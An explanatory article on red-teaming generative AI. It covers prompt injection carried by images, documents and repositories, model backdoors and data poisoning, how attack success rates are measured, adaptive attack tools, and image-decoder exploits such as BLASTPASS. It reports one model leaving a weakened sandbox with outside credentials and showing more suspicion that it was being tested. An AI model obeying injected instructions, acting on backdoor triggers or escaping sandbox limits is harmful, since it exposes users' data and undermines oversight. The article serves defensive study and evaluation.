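# How red teams test generative AI for malicious images, files and code backdoors, and how the risk compares with Internet-of-Things malware

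## How images, files and code become routes of attack

Generative AI systems produce text, images or computer code on request. Many also take in photographs, PDF files, web pages, emails and whole repositories of source code, any of which may come from strangers. People then open, publish or run much of the output. A system's *attack surface* is every point at which an attacker can put data or code into it or get something out. A *red team*, made up of people or automated tools, attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses before others do.

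The terms "infected file" and "backdoor" come from older malware, which infects personal computers and, more recently, routers and cameras. With generative AI, each term covers several mechanisms, and a defence against one may do nothing against another. Telling the mechanisms apart takes some knowledge of what happens to an image or file once a model receives it.

### How a picture enters a language model

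A language model works on a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, and everything it does afterwards is arithmetic on those lists. A *vision-language model* takes both images and text as input and answers in text, so it must turn images into embeddings too.

Qwen (2025), in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, describes a common arrangement of three modules. A vision encoder computes numerical features for small patches of the image. A "merger", which is a small two-layer network, compresses each 2×2 block of features into one visual token, a list of numbers as long as the ones the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the visual tokens along with the text. An earlier model, LLaVA, did the middle step with a single matrix. In the notation of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), slightly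 simplified, an encoder g turns the image X into features Z, and a trained matrix W turns the features into tokens H:

Z = g(X),  H = W · Z

The tokens H are designed to have the same dimension as word embeddings. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) represents the combined input as one list, [v₁, …, v_N, t₁, …, t_M], with the image tokens v followed by the text tokens t. Google's Gemma 3 converts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patch representations and then compresses these into 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token represents an area of roughly 56 × 56 pixels, and the whole image takes up about as much of the input as a long paragraph.

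*Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) distinguishes models made by attaching an encoder to a finished language model from "native" multimodal models, which learn visual and textual representations together and in some cases have no separate encoder. In Meta's Llama 4, according to NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, the software first builds a text sequence with placeholders for the image, then replaces them with image embeddings. In both designs, the image becomes additional entries in the sequence. In NVIDIA's example, a patch showing a sign with "STOP" on it has a representation close to that of the written word.

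### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software had a related problem called SQL injection. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written web application pastes whatever a visitor types into a form straight into a command. A visitor who types SQL can then read or change the database. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

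In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never have such a cure. He reasons that a model has no inherent category of "instruction" or "data"; it predicts the next token from all the text so far. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), gives the same cause in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, where it notes that data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels.

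Developers label each part of the input as coming from the operator, the user or a tool such as a web browser, and train the model to give these sources different weight. The labels help, but models don't always follow them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking from the style of a passage, and tend to rely on style when it conflicts with the label. In an ordinary model, a word has the same embedding whether it appears in an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes to build the distinction into the architecture by rotating the embeddings of data, such as the text of a document.

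Things can go wrong here without any attacker. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, describe a simulated email program whose model had orders to summarise messages and to ignore any request inside them. One message, about a team-building event, asked its recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent it. They also turned the idea into a measurement. Take a task s, some data d and a short extra request x, the *probe*. Run the model g once with the probe among the data and once with the probe among the instructions, and compare the two distributions of answers with some measure of difference D. The separation score is the average over many such triples:

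sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

A model that simply joins instructions and data together scores zero, because the probe has the same effect in both places. D is hard to compute for real models, so Zverev and colleagues check whether the answer contains a particular word instead. In one test, the task is to judge the mood of a sentence about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the probe is in the data and the answer contains "murder", the model has executed something it should only have processed. None of the models they tested achieved high separation. Those models are now old, but the score is still a useful way to describe the missing separation between instructions and data.

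In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in a model's input that make it depart from what its user or operator asked. The injection is *indirect* when the instructions arrive in content the model reads, such as a web page or an image. The attacker is then a third party, and NIST points out that the user is often the victim. In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the user, who gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse.

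Since an image joins the same sequence as the text, it can also carry an injection. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023) demonstrated this on two open-source models and noted that isolating a model from the internet is not enough, because an unwitting user may give it the image. The simplest method is to include writing in the scene. NVIDIA's red team showed a model a photograph of a person whose T-shirt bore a line of code, and the model treated the line as a request for a program. The team then used pictures without words: a printer, a waving person and a globe in a row led a model to write a program that prints "Hello, world". A filter that extracts text from images would not detect this instruction. These are NVIDIA's own demonstrations, and the company does not report how often they work.

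### What changes when the model can act

David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it. If the model can only return a score, the damage is limited to one undeserved interview.

In an *agent*, the software around the model treats the model's output as a request to use a tool (search the web, send an email, run a command), carries out the request, puts the result into the next prompt, and repeats the cycle. The model's output can therefore trigger actions, and each action may bring in more text written by a stranger. A *coding agent* works this way in a code repository, where it reads and edits files and runs commands. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) argued early on that combining retrieved content with calls to outside services lets attackers affect users remotely.

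To estimate how much harm an attack could do, David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools and assuming the worst case. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but he thinks language models are "inherently confusable", so he prefers limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. He cites one from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant that sorts mail from strangers would then be unable to forward the mailbox.

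Taking away the model's tools does not remove all the risk. Some chat programs display images in the model's reply, and NIST notes that attackers may be able to use this to leak data, because the user's own software fetches the image from an address that the model wrote.

### Infected images, and backdoors of two kinds

An "infected image" can mean a file that makes ordinary software run code. A viewer or browser has to decode an image file before showing it. If the decoder has a programming error, a deliberately malformed file may cause the software to run some of the file's bytes as instructions. This attack needs no AI model, and fixing the decoder stops it.

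The same phrase can mean a picture whose content instructs a model, like the T-shirt above. Such a file may be well formed. It opens as an ordinary photograph in a photo viewer and has an effect only when a vision-language model reads it.

The phrase can also mean a picture that activates a *model backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that someone has put into a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. According to *FreqDoor* (2026), the altered model must behave like the original on clean images and give the attacker's answer on images with the trigger. In a harmless example from *CBV* (2026), a backdoored model describes a picture as a group of skiers resting in the snow, but as a group of dogs once the trigger is added. The picture only activates behaviour that the attacker put into the model beforehand, so it would not have this effect on a model without the backdoor.

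A *code backdoor* is a deliberate weakness in a program that gives an attacker access, such as a login routine that accepts a secret second password. Because it is deliberate, somebody usually already knows where it is. An accidental flaw can be just as dangerous. For example, a programmer who forgets to use parameterised queries leaves the database open to attack. A model backdoor is in the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so people reviewing the program's code won't see it.

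A model with a backdoor may write insecure code whenever the trigger appears. Other models may also write a code backdoor because an injected instruction asked for it, or write accidental flaws because their training examples contained them. An insecure line in a model's output is therefore not enough to identify the cause. To show that a model backdoor produced it, a tester has to repeat the request with and without the suspected trigger and find a consistent difference.

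### Four routes to a user

Attacks through **content the model reads** require the least from an attacker. In an everyday case, a job applicant controls only their CV and never accesses the recruiter's system.

Another route is the **downloaded model**. The *model file* that a hobbyist downloads to run a free chatbot on a home computer holds the weights and settings, and sometimes code. Whoever published it could have trained a backdoor into the weights or included a program that runs when the model loads. Further training by the new owner may not remove a backdoor, since NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

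Strangers also contribute to the data that developers train on, much of which comes from the public web. *Data poisoning* means placing chosen examples in that data to change what a model learns. In 2016 Twitter users did something similar to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases it documents (Tay, Gmail's spam filter, the VirusTotal malware service) all involve systems that kept learning after release. NIST describes a different way to poison models trained on large web collections. A published dataset may be only a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the domains and change what they serve.

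The last route is **the output the user runs**. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for a script to rename holiday photographs and run it without reading it. A mistake in the script could delete the photographs even if no attacker is involved. An attack that began through any of the other routes may also reach the user's machine this way.

A single request can involve all four routes. For example, a developer wants a contact page on a small company's website, finds a suitable template in a stranger's repository, and asks a coding agent to add the page. The training data are the first route, because the model learned to write web forms from public code that anyone could have published. The model itself is another if the developer downloaded it from a public site instead of using a commercial service. When the agent opens the repository, it reads the stranger's instructions for use, the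 comments in the code and perhaps a screenshot of the finished page, any of which may contain an injection. If the agent also runs the template's installation script, the stranger's code executes directly, as it would if a human programmer ran it. The agent then writes the form, and the developer publishes it.

Suppose the finished form sends a copy of every message to an unknown address. The code that does this may have come straight from the template. Alternatively, the model may have followed an instruction in the repository, had a backdoor that something in the template triggered, or learned from poisoned examples to write forms this way. Each of these exposes the same data from the website's visitors. An investigator can separate the causes only by changing one thing at a time, first repeating the request without the stranger's files and then trying the same files with another model.

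### What each kind of evidence can establish

Controlled experiments can show cause and effect, though often on small open models and in artificial settings. Developers' test reports cover the models people use, with defences switched on, but the developer chose the attacks and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests. When researchers demonstrate an attack against a product, they prove that it worked at least once on one version, but not how often it would work, and the vendor may have fixed the weakness since. Scans of public repositories count suspicious files in circulation, but the count depends on the scanner's rules and doesn't show how many people opened the files. Incident records come closest to measuring actual harm, but they include only what somebody noticed and reported, so a short list is weak evidence of safety.

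Comparing numbers across studies is even harder. NIST says results routinely can't be compared because researchers use different assumptions and methods. It adds that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries an attack their designers did not foresee.

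## What red teams test and how they score it

When a company says it has red-teamed a product, it may mean anything from a few hours of asking difficult questions to an attack on the servers behind the product. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed industry exercises and the research literature, and found that basic questions about what the practice involves remained open. It described "red teaming" as useful as a broad label, but warned that offering it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater".

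*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is an insider account of Microsoft's AI red team, which by October 2024 had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including bare models and complete applications. The team starts from a possible harm and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. It also considers the model's capabilities. A large model may be able to interpret instructions written in base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits, but a small model may not, so testing the small one with encoded attacks would probably waste time.

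### What Microsoft's team attacked

In one operation, the team tested a vision-language model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content. The model often complied when the team overlaid malicious instructions on an image instead. This is a jailbreak because the attacker is the user, but Microsoft classifies the technique as "prompt injection" in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Companies may also use the two terms differently in their reports.

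The team has also hidden instructions in documents "in a variety of operations" to change a model's behaviour and extract private data. One operation combined several weaknesses, most of which a test of the model alone would have missed. The testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to identify an application's internal Python functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data.

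Another operation targeted a video-processing service built on generative AI, without deceiving a model. The service used an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for decoding video. An attacker could upload a specially made playlist file to make the service send requests to internal resources that outsiders should not reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment.

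Microsoft's team puts less weight on attacks that use *gradients*, calculations of how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. Attackers can use them to design an image whose pixels differ only slightly from those of an ordinary picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that simple methods often work as well or better, and that gradient methods usually need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. They cite an analysis of 100 phishing web pages that got past a detector. The people who made the pages had relied on tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. These findings are a good reason to try simple attacks first, but they don't show that altered pixels are harmless.

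### Which surfaces appear in published tests

Developers usually publish their test results in a *system card*, a document released with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers the model as a coding agent and in "computer use", where it operates a computer's graphical interface. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. It also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran these agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the results are better evidence about the model itself than about the deployed product.

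Such tests are now routine at Anthropic. The company reported that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting injections during coding, computer use and browser use. The Sonnet 5 card also includes injection tests, for which Anthropic used a new benchmark alongside its other methods. An earlier card has separate sections on adaptive attackers in the same three settings as for Opus 5. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common industry practice in which developers use an automated attacker to find injections and then train the model to resist them. It cites Google's work on Gemini and OpenAI's work on its Atlas browser as examples.

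Red teams test the code a model produces in a different way. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model at NVIDIA to pursue any goal described in ordinary language, such as getting another model to write malware. They note that most automated red teaming relies on classifiers for offensive or criminal content, and that the training data for those classifiers contain few examples of malware or data theft. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026, has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, from which programmers install other people's code.

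NVIDIA's *How Hackers Exploit AI's Problem-Solving Instincts* follows the wordless pictures described earlier with image tests in which the model has to solve a puzzle to find the instruction.

| Surface | Who reports testing it | How regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Text in images | Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft; NVIDIA | Sometimes |
| Altered pixels | None of Microsoft's five case studies | Unknown |
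| Documents | Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft | Repeatedly at Microsoft |
| Web pages | Anthropic; OpenAI, as cited by He and colleagues | Routinely at Anthropic |
| Repositories | Anthropic, through injection tests on coding agents | Routinely at Anthropic, for coding agents in general |
| Generated code | Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA; Anthropic, through malicious requests to a coding agent | Sometimes |
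| Model files | None of Microsoft's five case studies | Unknown |
| Training data | None of Microsoft's five case studies | Unknown |

A surface marked "unknown" may still be tested. A company may scan every model file it downloads but regard this as ordinary security work rather than red teaming. Training data are also hard for a red team to test, because red teams usually attack finished products and poisoning happens before the product exists. The entry for repositories is less certain than it looks, because a coding agent also reads web pages and command output, and an injection test may use either of those instead.

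### One validation from start to finish

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attack on an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant puts a malicious link in its summary. If a tester sees this happen once, the team has to settle several things before repeating the attack, so that others can check the result.

The test begins with a *threat model*, which states who is attacking, what they are attacking and what they are able to do. Microsoft's version lists the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness they exploit and the impact. In this case the actor is an outsider who can send email, and the victim is the person who reads the summary. The team also records the exact version of the assistant and which safeguards are on, because a result for one configuration may not hold for another.

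Red teams next set the attacker's access and budget. The scammer cannot see the victim's summaries or change the assistant's standing orders. But a patient scammer could open an account with the same service and rehearse there, so it would be unwise to assume that the attacker gets no feedback. In their own tests, He et al. generously assume that the attacker knows which defence is in use, may query the agent repeatedly and sees what it does each time. A budget of 100 messages will give a different success rate from a budget of 250 rehearsals followed by a single message.

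The goal must be something the team can observe, such as "The summary contains a link to this address", where the address is a harmless page that the team owns. A goal like "The assistant misleads the user" leaves too much room for argument about whether it was met.

For a goal like that, a short program can judge success by searching each summary for the address. Many other goals need a person or a language model as the judge. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, language models are adequate judges of simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine or cybersecurity. Padmakumar and colleagues used a language model with written criteria to judge attacks during training. They then scored attacks on unfamiliar goals with separate detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. Using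 separate judges is sensible because an attacking model may learn to exploit the mistakes of the judge it was trained against.

The team then runs the attack many times because a model can give different answers to the same input. When Microsoft tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. The email test also needs a control, in which the team sends the same messages without the hidden instruction.

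Finally, the developers change the product and the team tests it again. The team should try new attacks as well as the original message, because a filter that recognises that message may miss a reworded one. It should also test ordinary mail, because an assistant that refused to summarise anything would get a perfect security score. A study by He and colleagues gives a less extreme example. Under one kind of attack, a filter called PromptGuard reduced successful hijackings of a small agent from 46.19% to 0.24%, but the agent finished the user's task in only 16.19% of the attacked runs, compared with 31.90% when it had no defence. The filter discards any piece of data it flags, including any part the user needed.

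Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, which it calls "break-fix cycles". Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that a repair may introduce new risks, and they don't expect the process to produce a perfectly secure system. They aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

### What an attack success rate means

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. A small rate per attempt can become a large one when the attacker is free to try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, all 100 fail with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

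1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Assuming that attempts are independent can greatly overstate the success rate of repeated attacks. The security firm Gray Swan measured success rates against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, of 4.7% for a single strong injection, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

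A likely explanation is that some targets are much easier than others. Imagine 100 targets, of which two always fall to an injection and 98 never do. The average rate is 2% on the first attempt and still 2% after 100. More generally, if the chance p varies from target to target around an average p̄, then for k attempts

average of [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ

The 87% is thus the most an attacker could expect from blind repetition at an average success rate of 2%. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better, because each attempt is then more likely to succeed than the last.

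Readers also need to know what a developer has counted. In tests of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, but reported the percentage of individual attempts that succeeded. For Opus 4.5 this was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards, and for Sonnet 4.5 it was 13.8% and 1.9%. Each figure is based on a respectable sample of roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, but a 1.4% rate could mean that the attacker succeeded many times in a few environments or once in many. The share of environments in which the attacker succeeded at least once would be more informative for users, because an attacker needs to break into an account only once.

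A score of zero has its own difficulty. Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. The usual 95% upper bound is the success rate p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,  so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The test therefore rules out success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. (If all n attempts fail, the upper bound is about 3/n.) At a rate of 1%, a persistent attacker would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

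The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. By the same calculation, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%, provided that the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will meet. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These are large improvements on Opus 4.5, but browser-based prompt injection may still be unsolved.

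The bound applies only to the setting tested. VentureBeat compared results for Claude Opus 4.6 in different settings. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts produced no success, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5%. In a graphical interface, with the model's extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

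A model's behaviour may also differ between a test and ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation organisation METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In Anthropic's own tests, the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an enclosure meant to confine it, in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios. The figure for the earlier Mythos 5 was 39%. But the new model also expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, and more runs of the same test would not remove that uncertainty.

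### Why fixed test sets flatter a defence

A *static* attack uses text written in advance, which the tester places in a document or web page and does not adapt to the target's responses. Static tests take little effort to run and repeat, and they allow a fair comparison between models. But developers can see the published examples, so a model may learn to ignore them while remaining vulnerable to other wordings, and its score would still improve. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that high scores on such benchmarks can create a false sense of security.

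An *adaptive* attack changes in response to the target and its defences. He et al. distinguish two senses of the term. The attacker may know how the defence works, or may refine an attack by trying it repeatedly. They used two automated searches that refine attacks through repeated attempts. TAP builds a tree of rewritten injections and drops the weak branches, while a genetic search keeps a varied collection of injections and produces new versions from earlier ones. Both allow about 250 attempts per task.

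SecOPD, a defence that trains the model itself, held the average success rate of five static attacks on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.52%, but genetic search succeeded on 30% of its tasks against the same model. With Meta-SecAlign, another trained defence, on a small Llama model, the success rate was 0.81% for static attacks and 12.5% for genetic search. Part of each gap comes from the choice of tasks. The static attacks ran on 420 tasks, while the searches ran on 40 that He and colleagues had selected because they were vulnerable. The figures therefore show that a defence with a near-zero static score can still fail often, but they do not isolate how much adaptation alone raises the success rate.

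Testers can also train a model to attack. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Their attacker sees only the target's outputs. For each task it writes a group of injections, and injection i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if the target does what the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. Leaving out a small constant, the standard method then gives each injection an "advantage":

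Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes injections with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one injection in a group of 16 works, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. This happens with most groups when the defence is strong. When an injection does succeed, the attacker tends to copy it and stop exploring.

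PISmith counters this by encouraging more varied output while successes are scarce and by multiplying the advantage of a rare success, by a factor of up to five in the example that Yin and colleagues give. They trained the attacker on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and evaluated it on 13 benchmarks. It had higher success rates than seven other attack methods, including RL-Hammer, an earlier tool that deals with scarce rewards by training on undefended and defended models together. None of the leading defences resisted PISmith while remaining fully useful.

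### More successful attacks, weaker training

A study by He and colleagues tested whether a red team with more successful attacks helps defenders more. It used two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 simulated tasks that involved shopping, the code-hosting site GitHub and daily life. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

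The researchers then retrained copies of the model on each collection and attacked them on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a separate benchmark, with ten tasks each simulating banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They used TAP, genetic search and a static attack that imitates chat formatting, and scored each model by whichever attack did best. After reinforcement learning, the best attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection in 11.

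The researchers repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and with a simpler training method, in which the model imitates recorded correct actions. PIPETTE-Red, in the last column below, is their own attack tool.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
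| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but outside the first row the difference is only one or two tasks. Even the first row's difference, 19 against 11, is not decisive. If the two results came from separate random samples, a rough 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 41 percentage points. Both copies faced the same 40 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might be more precise. The tasks were also unusually hard, because He and colleagues chose ones on which static attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. They describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate for all tasks. The experiment is stronger evidence that a larger collection doesn't necessarily help than that it does harm.

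They attribute this to the attack tools repeating themselves. Once an attacker finds that a model will obey a message claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can use the same trick on hundreds of tasks. Both tools have measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy its variety measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

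To count tricks instead of wordings, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent. They turned the descriptions into lists of numbers, the columns of a matrix X, and looked for a small "dictionary" D of recurring techniques from which the descriptions could be rebuilt:

minimise ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The matrix Γ records how much of each technique goes into each description. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second favours explanations that use few techniques. Another language model then grades how fully the dictionary explains a new injection, from 0 to 1. For unfamiliar attacks on Qwen3-4B, scores for the dictionary from RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, while scores for the one from PISmith's stagnated or declined after the first stages of training.

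PIPETTE-Red uses this grade, written ES, as part of its reward. With s equal to 1 for a successful injection and 0 for a failure, the additional reward is

s × (1 − ES)

A working injection that reuses an old trick gets almost no extra reward, even if its wording is new. With this reward, the dictionary's grade rose to about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B, and training on the resulting collection gave the fewest hijackings in every row of the table. PIPETTE-Red also succeeded on more training tasks than either rival (70.54%) and collected the most injections (8,299), so a large collection is no handicap if it contains different techniques. He and colleagues don't claim to have proved that variety is the whole cause, since the collections also differed in size and sampling. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement.

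When a developer claims to have trained on thousands of successful attacks, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests asking how many were really the same attack. The claim is hard to interpret without that number.

The complete PIPETTE system adds a second stage, which trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. Of the three models that faced the adaptive searches, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had the worst result, with 4 hijackings in 40 tasks, compared with 37 under the same search without PIPETTE. The attacker was a model with only 4 billion parameters and no instructions written specifically to defeat PIPETTE. He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might achieve more.

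## Whether a picture or document made by a model can infect a computer

Whether a file made by a model can infect a computer depends more on the file's format and the program that opens it than on whether the model obeys an attacker, which is what the tests described so far mostly measure. An ordinary picture from an image generator contains nothing for a computer to run. Vector drawings, web pages and office documents can contain scripts or commands, which a model can write as easily as prose.

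### Why a generated picture is not a program

An image generator produces an array of numbers, usually between 0 and 255, for the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Ordinary software called an encoder compresses the array and saves it as a PNG, JPEG or WebP file. An image viewer decodes the file and displays the pixels. It never runs the pixel values as code, so if they happened to match the bytes of a virus, the user would see coloured specks. The picture may still contain an instruction for a model that reads it, which is a different kind of attack.

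An image or document can, however, infect a computer if the program that opens it has a flaw. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) describes an attack on the iPhone of someone who worked for a civil-society organisation based in Washington. The attackers sent malicious images by iMessage to install Pegasus, which is commercial spyware, and the victim did not have to tap anything. The flaw, CVE-2023-4863, was in libwebp, a library that Chrome and many other programs use to decode WebP images.

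WebP's lossless mode uses Huffman coding, which gives short codes to common values and long codes to rare ones. Suppose, to simplify, that half the pixels in a picture are red, a quarter green and a quarter blue. The encoder could use the codes 0, 10 and 11, whose lengths are 1, 2 and 2. The file stores only the lengths, from which the decoder rebuilds a lookup table. In a complete code for two or more values, the lengths l₁ to lₙ satisfy

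2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … + 2^(−lₙ) = 1

In the example, ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1. The library reserved enough memory for the largest table that a valid code could need, but it built the table before checking that the code was valid, as Beer explains in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025). Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* shows that a deliberately incomplete code could make the decoder write past the end of the reserved memory. An attacker who can do that may be able to alter other data and take control of the program.

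A normal encoder calculates the code lengths by counting pixel values, so it produces a complete code for any picture. In the sample that Beer analysed, the compressed image data took up 1,052 bytes, nearly all of them malicious tables. Almost all of the remaining 5.5 megabytes sat in a metadata field meant for camera manufacturers' notes, which held the code the attackers wanted to run and data to arrange the phone's memory. An image generator produces only the pixels and doesn't control the tables or metadata. However, another decoder might mishandle a valid file, in which case a generated picture could trigger the error.

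Apple released its fix on 7 September 2023, and Google updated Chrome five days later. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023), the flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and was fixed in libwebp 1.3.2. Updates protect only the people who install them, and Beer later received crash logs from devices that attackers had targeted in November, two months after the fix.

Similar attacks have followed. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found Android spyware called LANDFALL in DNG photographs that exploited a flaw in Samsung's image library. iTnews' *Commercial spyware targeted Samsung Galaxy users for months* dates the samples from July 2024 to February 2025 and places the targets in the Middle East. Samsung fixed the flaw in April 2025. Researchers also keep finding new decoder errors. The Zero Day Initiative's *Apple macOS ImageIO SGI File Parsing Integer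 Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes one in Apple's image software.

Generative AI had no known part in BLASTPASS or LANDFALL. Both attacks used a *zero-day*, a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days known to have been exploited in 2025 across all kinds of software, including 15 in mobile devices. For the first time, they attributed more of the 90 to commercial surveillance companies than to traditional state espionage groups. Still, most people who keep their phones updated are probably at little risk from a malformed picture, though activists and journalists may have good reason to use Apple's restrictive Lockdown Mode, which Citizen Lab recommends.

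### Data hidden in a picture

A picture can also hold hidden data. The simplest method changes the last binary digit of each colour value, which might turn a 200 into a 201, a difference nobody can see. With one hidden digit per value, the 1,024 × 1,024 picture has room for about 393 kilobytes, enough for a small program. The viewer still displays only colours, so another program already on the victim's computer has to extract the hidden data and run them.

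Real campaigns follow this pattern. Help Net Security's *PureLogs infostealer is stealing credentials worldwide* (2026) describes a password stealer hidden in cat photographs. Victims were emailed an archive disguised as an invoice, with a script inside. When run, the script started a program that downloaded a photograph, extracted the hidden data and ran it. Viewing the photograph alone would not have infected the computer. The Hacker News' *Steganography Explained* (2025) describes another campaign, in which the victim had to follow a link in a PDF, open the downloaded file and restart the computer before a script fetched the picture.

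A picture that contains malicious code may arrive with the program that reads it. ETV Bharat's *GhostPoster Malware Campaign Targets Chrome, Firefox, And Edge Users With Malicious Extensions* (January 2026) reported on 17 browser extensions that had malicious code in their own icons. People had downloaded the extensions more than 840,000 times.

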